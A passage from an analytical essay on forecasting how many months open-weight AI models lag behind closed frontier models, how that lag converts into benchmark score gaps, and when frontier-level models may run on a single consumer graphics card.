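The lag on the day of the forecast is a poor choice because it depends on how recently a new open-weight leader came out. In the simplified history of the two Kimi releases, the lag fell from 194 days to 64 between 3 and 4 November, so two people forecasting a day apart would have given dates more than four months apart. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that just before that drop, the models Chinese developers had released since Kimi K3 had attracted little notice, and people were asking whether Chinese AI was finished.

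The lag at release is steadier, but forecasts based on it can still be too early because of how it is counted. The first-above convention counts from the release of a closed model that the follower has usually not matched yet. On the ECI, Kimi K3's first-above lag is 133 days, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 to Kimi K3's 157.3. By 1 September, GPT-5.4 Pro had been out for 180 days and no open-weight model had reached its score.

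The last-beaten lag is a better basis for forecasting because it measures how long open-weight models took to reach a closed model's level, provided no earlier open-weight model had already passed that closed model. Kimi K3's last-beaten lag is 161 days, the time open-weight models took to reach the level of GPT-5.3 Codex.

Raschka's figures can be used to test such a forecast on a single index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by the first-above rule. Adding 95 days to Claude Fable 5's release date of 9 June gives a forecast of 12 September for the first open-weight model at Fable 5's level. The first such model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came 53 days after that date.

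A forecast should also include a range. On Epoch AI's scale, the lags measured so far behind closed models released since o1-preview range from 4.3 to 9.4 months. Applying that range to Fable 5 gives a forecast of mid-October 2026 to late March 2027.

### When the frontier jumps

AISI warned that its measured cyber lag of four to seven months did not predict a repeat of the April 2026 jumps. The open-weight models it tested had matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, so the lag could not be used to estimate how hard the April level would be to reach.

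Someone who ignored the warning would have forecast a match between August and November. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still well below the leading American models in July. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Its weights were due in late August, near the early end of the forecast. In October, it was still behind both April models on Epoch AI's broader cyber scale. The forecast therefore worked for building exploits but had not yet been confirmed for cyber ability as a whole.

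The lags after earlier jumps in capability give little help in predicting the next one. Open-weight developers took 16 months to match GPT-4 and about four to match o1-preview. A forecaster who applied the GPT-4 lag to o1-preview in September 2024 would have expected an open-weight match in January 2026, about a year too late.

### Converting months into points

A forecast of how much worse the follower will be needs a different quantity, the score gap:

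score gap = lag × speed of the frontier

Speed here means the frontier's average speed over the months of the lag. If the lag stays at four months, the gap is 8 points when the frontier gains 2 points a month and 16 points when it gains 4. The table shows how the gap grows from 8 points to 16 after a frontier at 100 points speeds up.

| Months after the speed-up | Frontier | Follower, four months behind | Score gap |
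|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 108 | 96 | 12 |
| 4 | 116 | 100 | 16 |
| 8 | 132 | 116 | 16 |

The lag stays constant while the score gap doubles within four months, so people looking at the same data can call the gap either steady or growing. To keep the score gap at 8 points, the follower would have to cut its lag to two months.

Progress did speed up in roughly this way. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived. At those rates, a four-month lag equals a gap of 2 points before reasoning models and 4.7 points after. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* instead splits the history at April 2024 and finds a rise of about 8 points a year before and 15 after, which widens the four-month gap from 2.7 points to 5. With either split, open-weight models could have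 stayed the same number of months behind while the gap in ability roughly doubled.

The formula closely predicts Kimi K3's gap at launch. Kimi K3's first-above lag was 4.4 months, which at 14 points a year gives a predicted gap of 5.1 points. The actual gap to Claude Fable 5 was 5.15 points. The close match is partly luck, since the last-beaten lag of 5.3 months would have given a prediction of 6.2 points.

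A defender who wants to know when attackers will be able to download a given ability needs the lag in months. A company deciding whether the cheaper model will keep up with a rival's product needs the gap in points, or better still the odds of success. On CAISI's scale, an eight-month lag at 54 points a month is a gap of 432 points, so the leader's odds of solving a task are 12 times the follower's. If the frontier moved twice as fast and the lag stayed at eight months, the ratio would be about 145.

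One can forecast a follower's score on a future date by subtracting the gap from the frontier's expected score on that date. Epoch AI's trend line rises 14 points a year and, extended to 31 December 2026, reaches 169.9, so a follower 4.4 months behind would score about 164.8. But the 90% range for the next frontier model at that date runs from 166.2 to 176.3, which is from three months of progress below the trend to more than five months above it, so even someone who knew the future lag exactly could not predict the follower's score closely.

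### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin forecast, tongue in cheek, that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December, meaning an open-weight model that scored at least as high as the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag on that index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and Dborin got the date by extending a line of best fit to the point where the lag reached zero.

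A straight line is an odd model for a lag because it does not stop at zero. Extended into 2027, it would put closed models behind open-weight ones by a growing number of months. The date it reaches zero also depends heavily on which models are used to draw it, as yaroslavvb's lags on the same index show. A line from DeepSeek V3 (9.8 months) through DeepSeek V4 Pro (2.2 months) reaches zero in September 2026. A line from V3 through GLM-5.2 (3.4 months) reaches zero in late March 2027. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4 Pro, but using it instead moves the forecast date more than six months later.

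The shrinking depends on the index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* makes the same kind of chart with ECI scores and does not find the collapse at the end. The post suggests that the Intelligence Index may mislead because it lacks the logistic curve that the ECI uses. The missing curve is probably not the whole reason, since a first-above lag depends only on the order of the models. The two indices must also rank some models differently, probably because they contain different tests.

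On the day itself, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the leader on the Progress Index, a lag of 93 days by Raschka's count. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released two days earlier, scored even lower.

The forecast was about the Intelligence Index, however, where the result depends on the version. Willison reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. According to 佘, Artificial Analysis expected the release of the weights to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September. If it was the first closed model to reach 55, the lag on that version was between one and two months when the weights came out, which is the closest the forecast came to being right.

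Artificial Analysis replaced that version on 27 October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on 4 December, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Those figures match the October scores of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so they seem to leave out Fable 5.2, and the gap to the leader may have been larger. A forecaster who names an index should also name its version, because the publisher may revise the index before the forecast date and change the answer.

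Dborin's average lag across 18 benchmarks, which was flat at just under five months, would have forecast the lag somewhat better than the falling line. It would have placed the open-weight leader of 3 December level with the closed frontier of early July, while the Progress Index placed it level with the frontier of 1 September. The flat line therefore overestimated the lag by about two months, and the falling line underestimated it by three. A month earlier, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, the flat line would have underestimated the lag, and the falling line would have been much further off.

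### From downloadable to usable at home

All these forecasts concern models that people can download, but few people can run them on their own machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Even at 8 bits each, they would fill the memory of 88 Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards. The smaller GLM-5.2, which Artificial Analysis lists at 753 billion parameters, would fill the memory of 12 such cards even at 4 bits each. The leading models have also been growing. Moonshot's earlier K2 series had about one trillion parameters.

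In August 2025 Epoch AI measured the lag for models that fit on one top consumer graphics card. For the newest card, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, it included models of up to about 40 billion parameters. It compared them with the best models of any size on four measures: GPQA Diamond, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and LMArena's ratings from users' votes. The small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

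Applying one rule to a small model from each year, using Epoch AI's ECI scores, gives a rough update. The lags are in months, as of each model's release.

| Small model | Released | ECI | First-above | Last-beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 136.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 14 April 2026 | 145.0 | 11.9 | 12.5 |

The first-above lag grew by four months and the last-beaten lag by less than two, so the consumer lag may have lengthened a little. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the score for gpt-oss-20b is especially uncertain. "Within about a year" still described the best small models fairly well in spring 2026. When Alibaba released the Qwen model, the best open-weight model of any size was 4.8 months behind by the first-above rule, so having to fit on one card added about seven months to the lag.

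For home use, adding 12 months to GPT-5.5's release date gives a forecast that a model of its level will run on a single consumer graphics card around April 2027. The 90% interval for the Qwen model's score corresponds to first-above lags of 8 to 16 months, which widens the forecast to between late December 2026 and August 2027.
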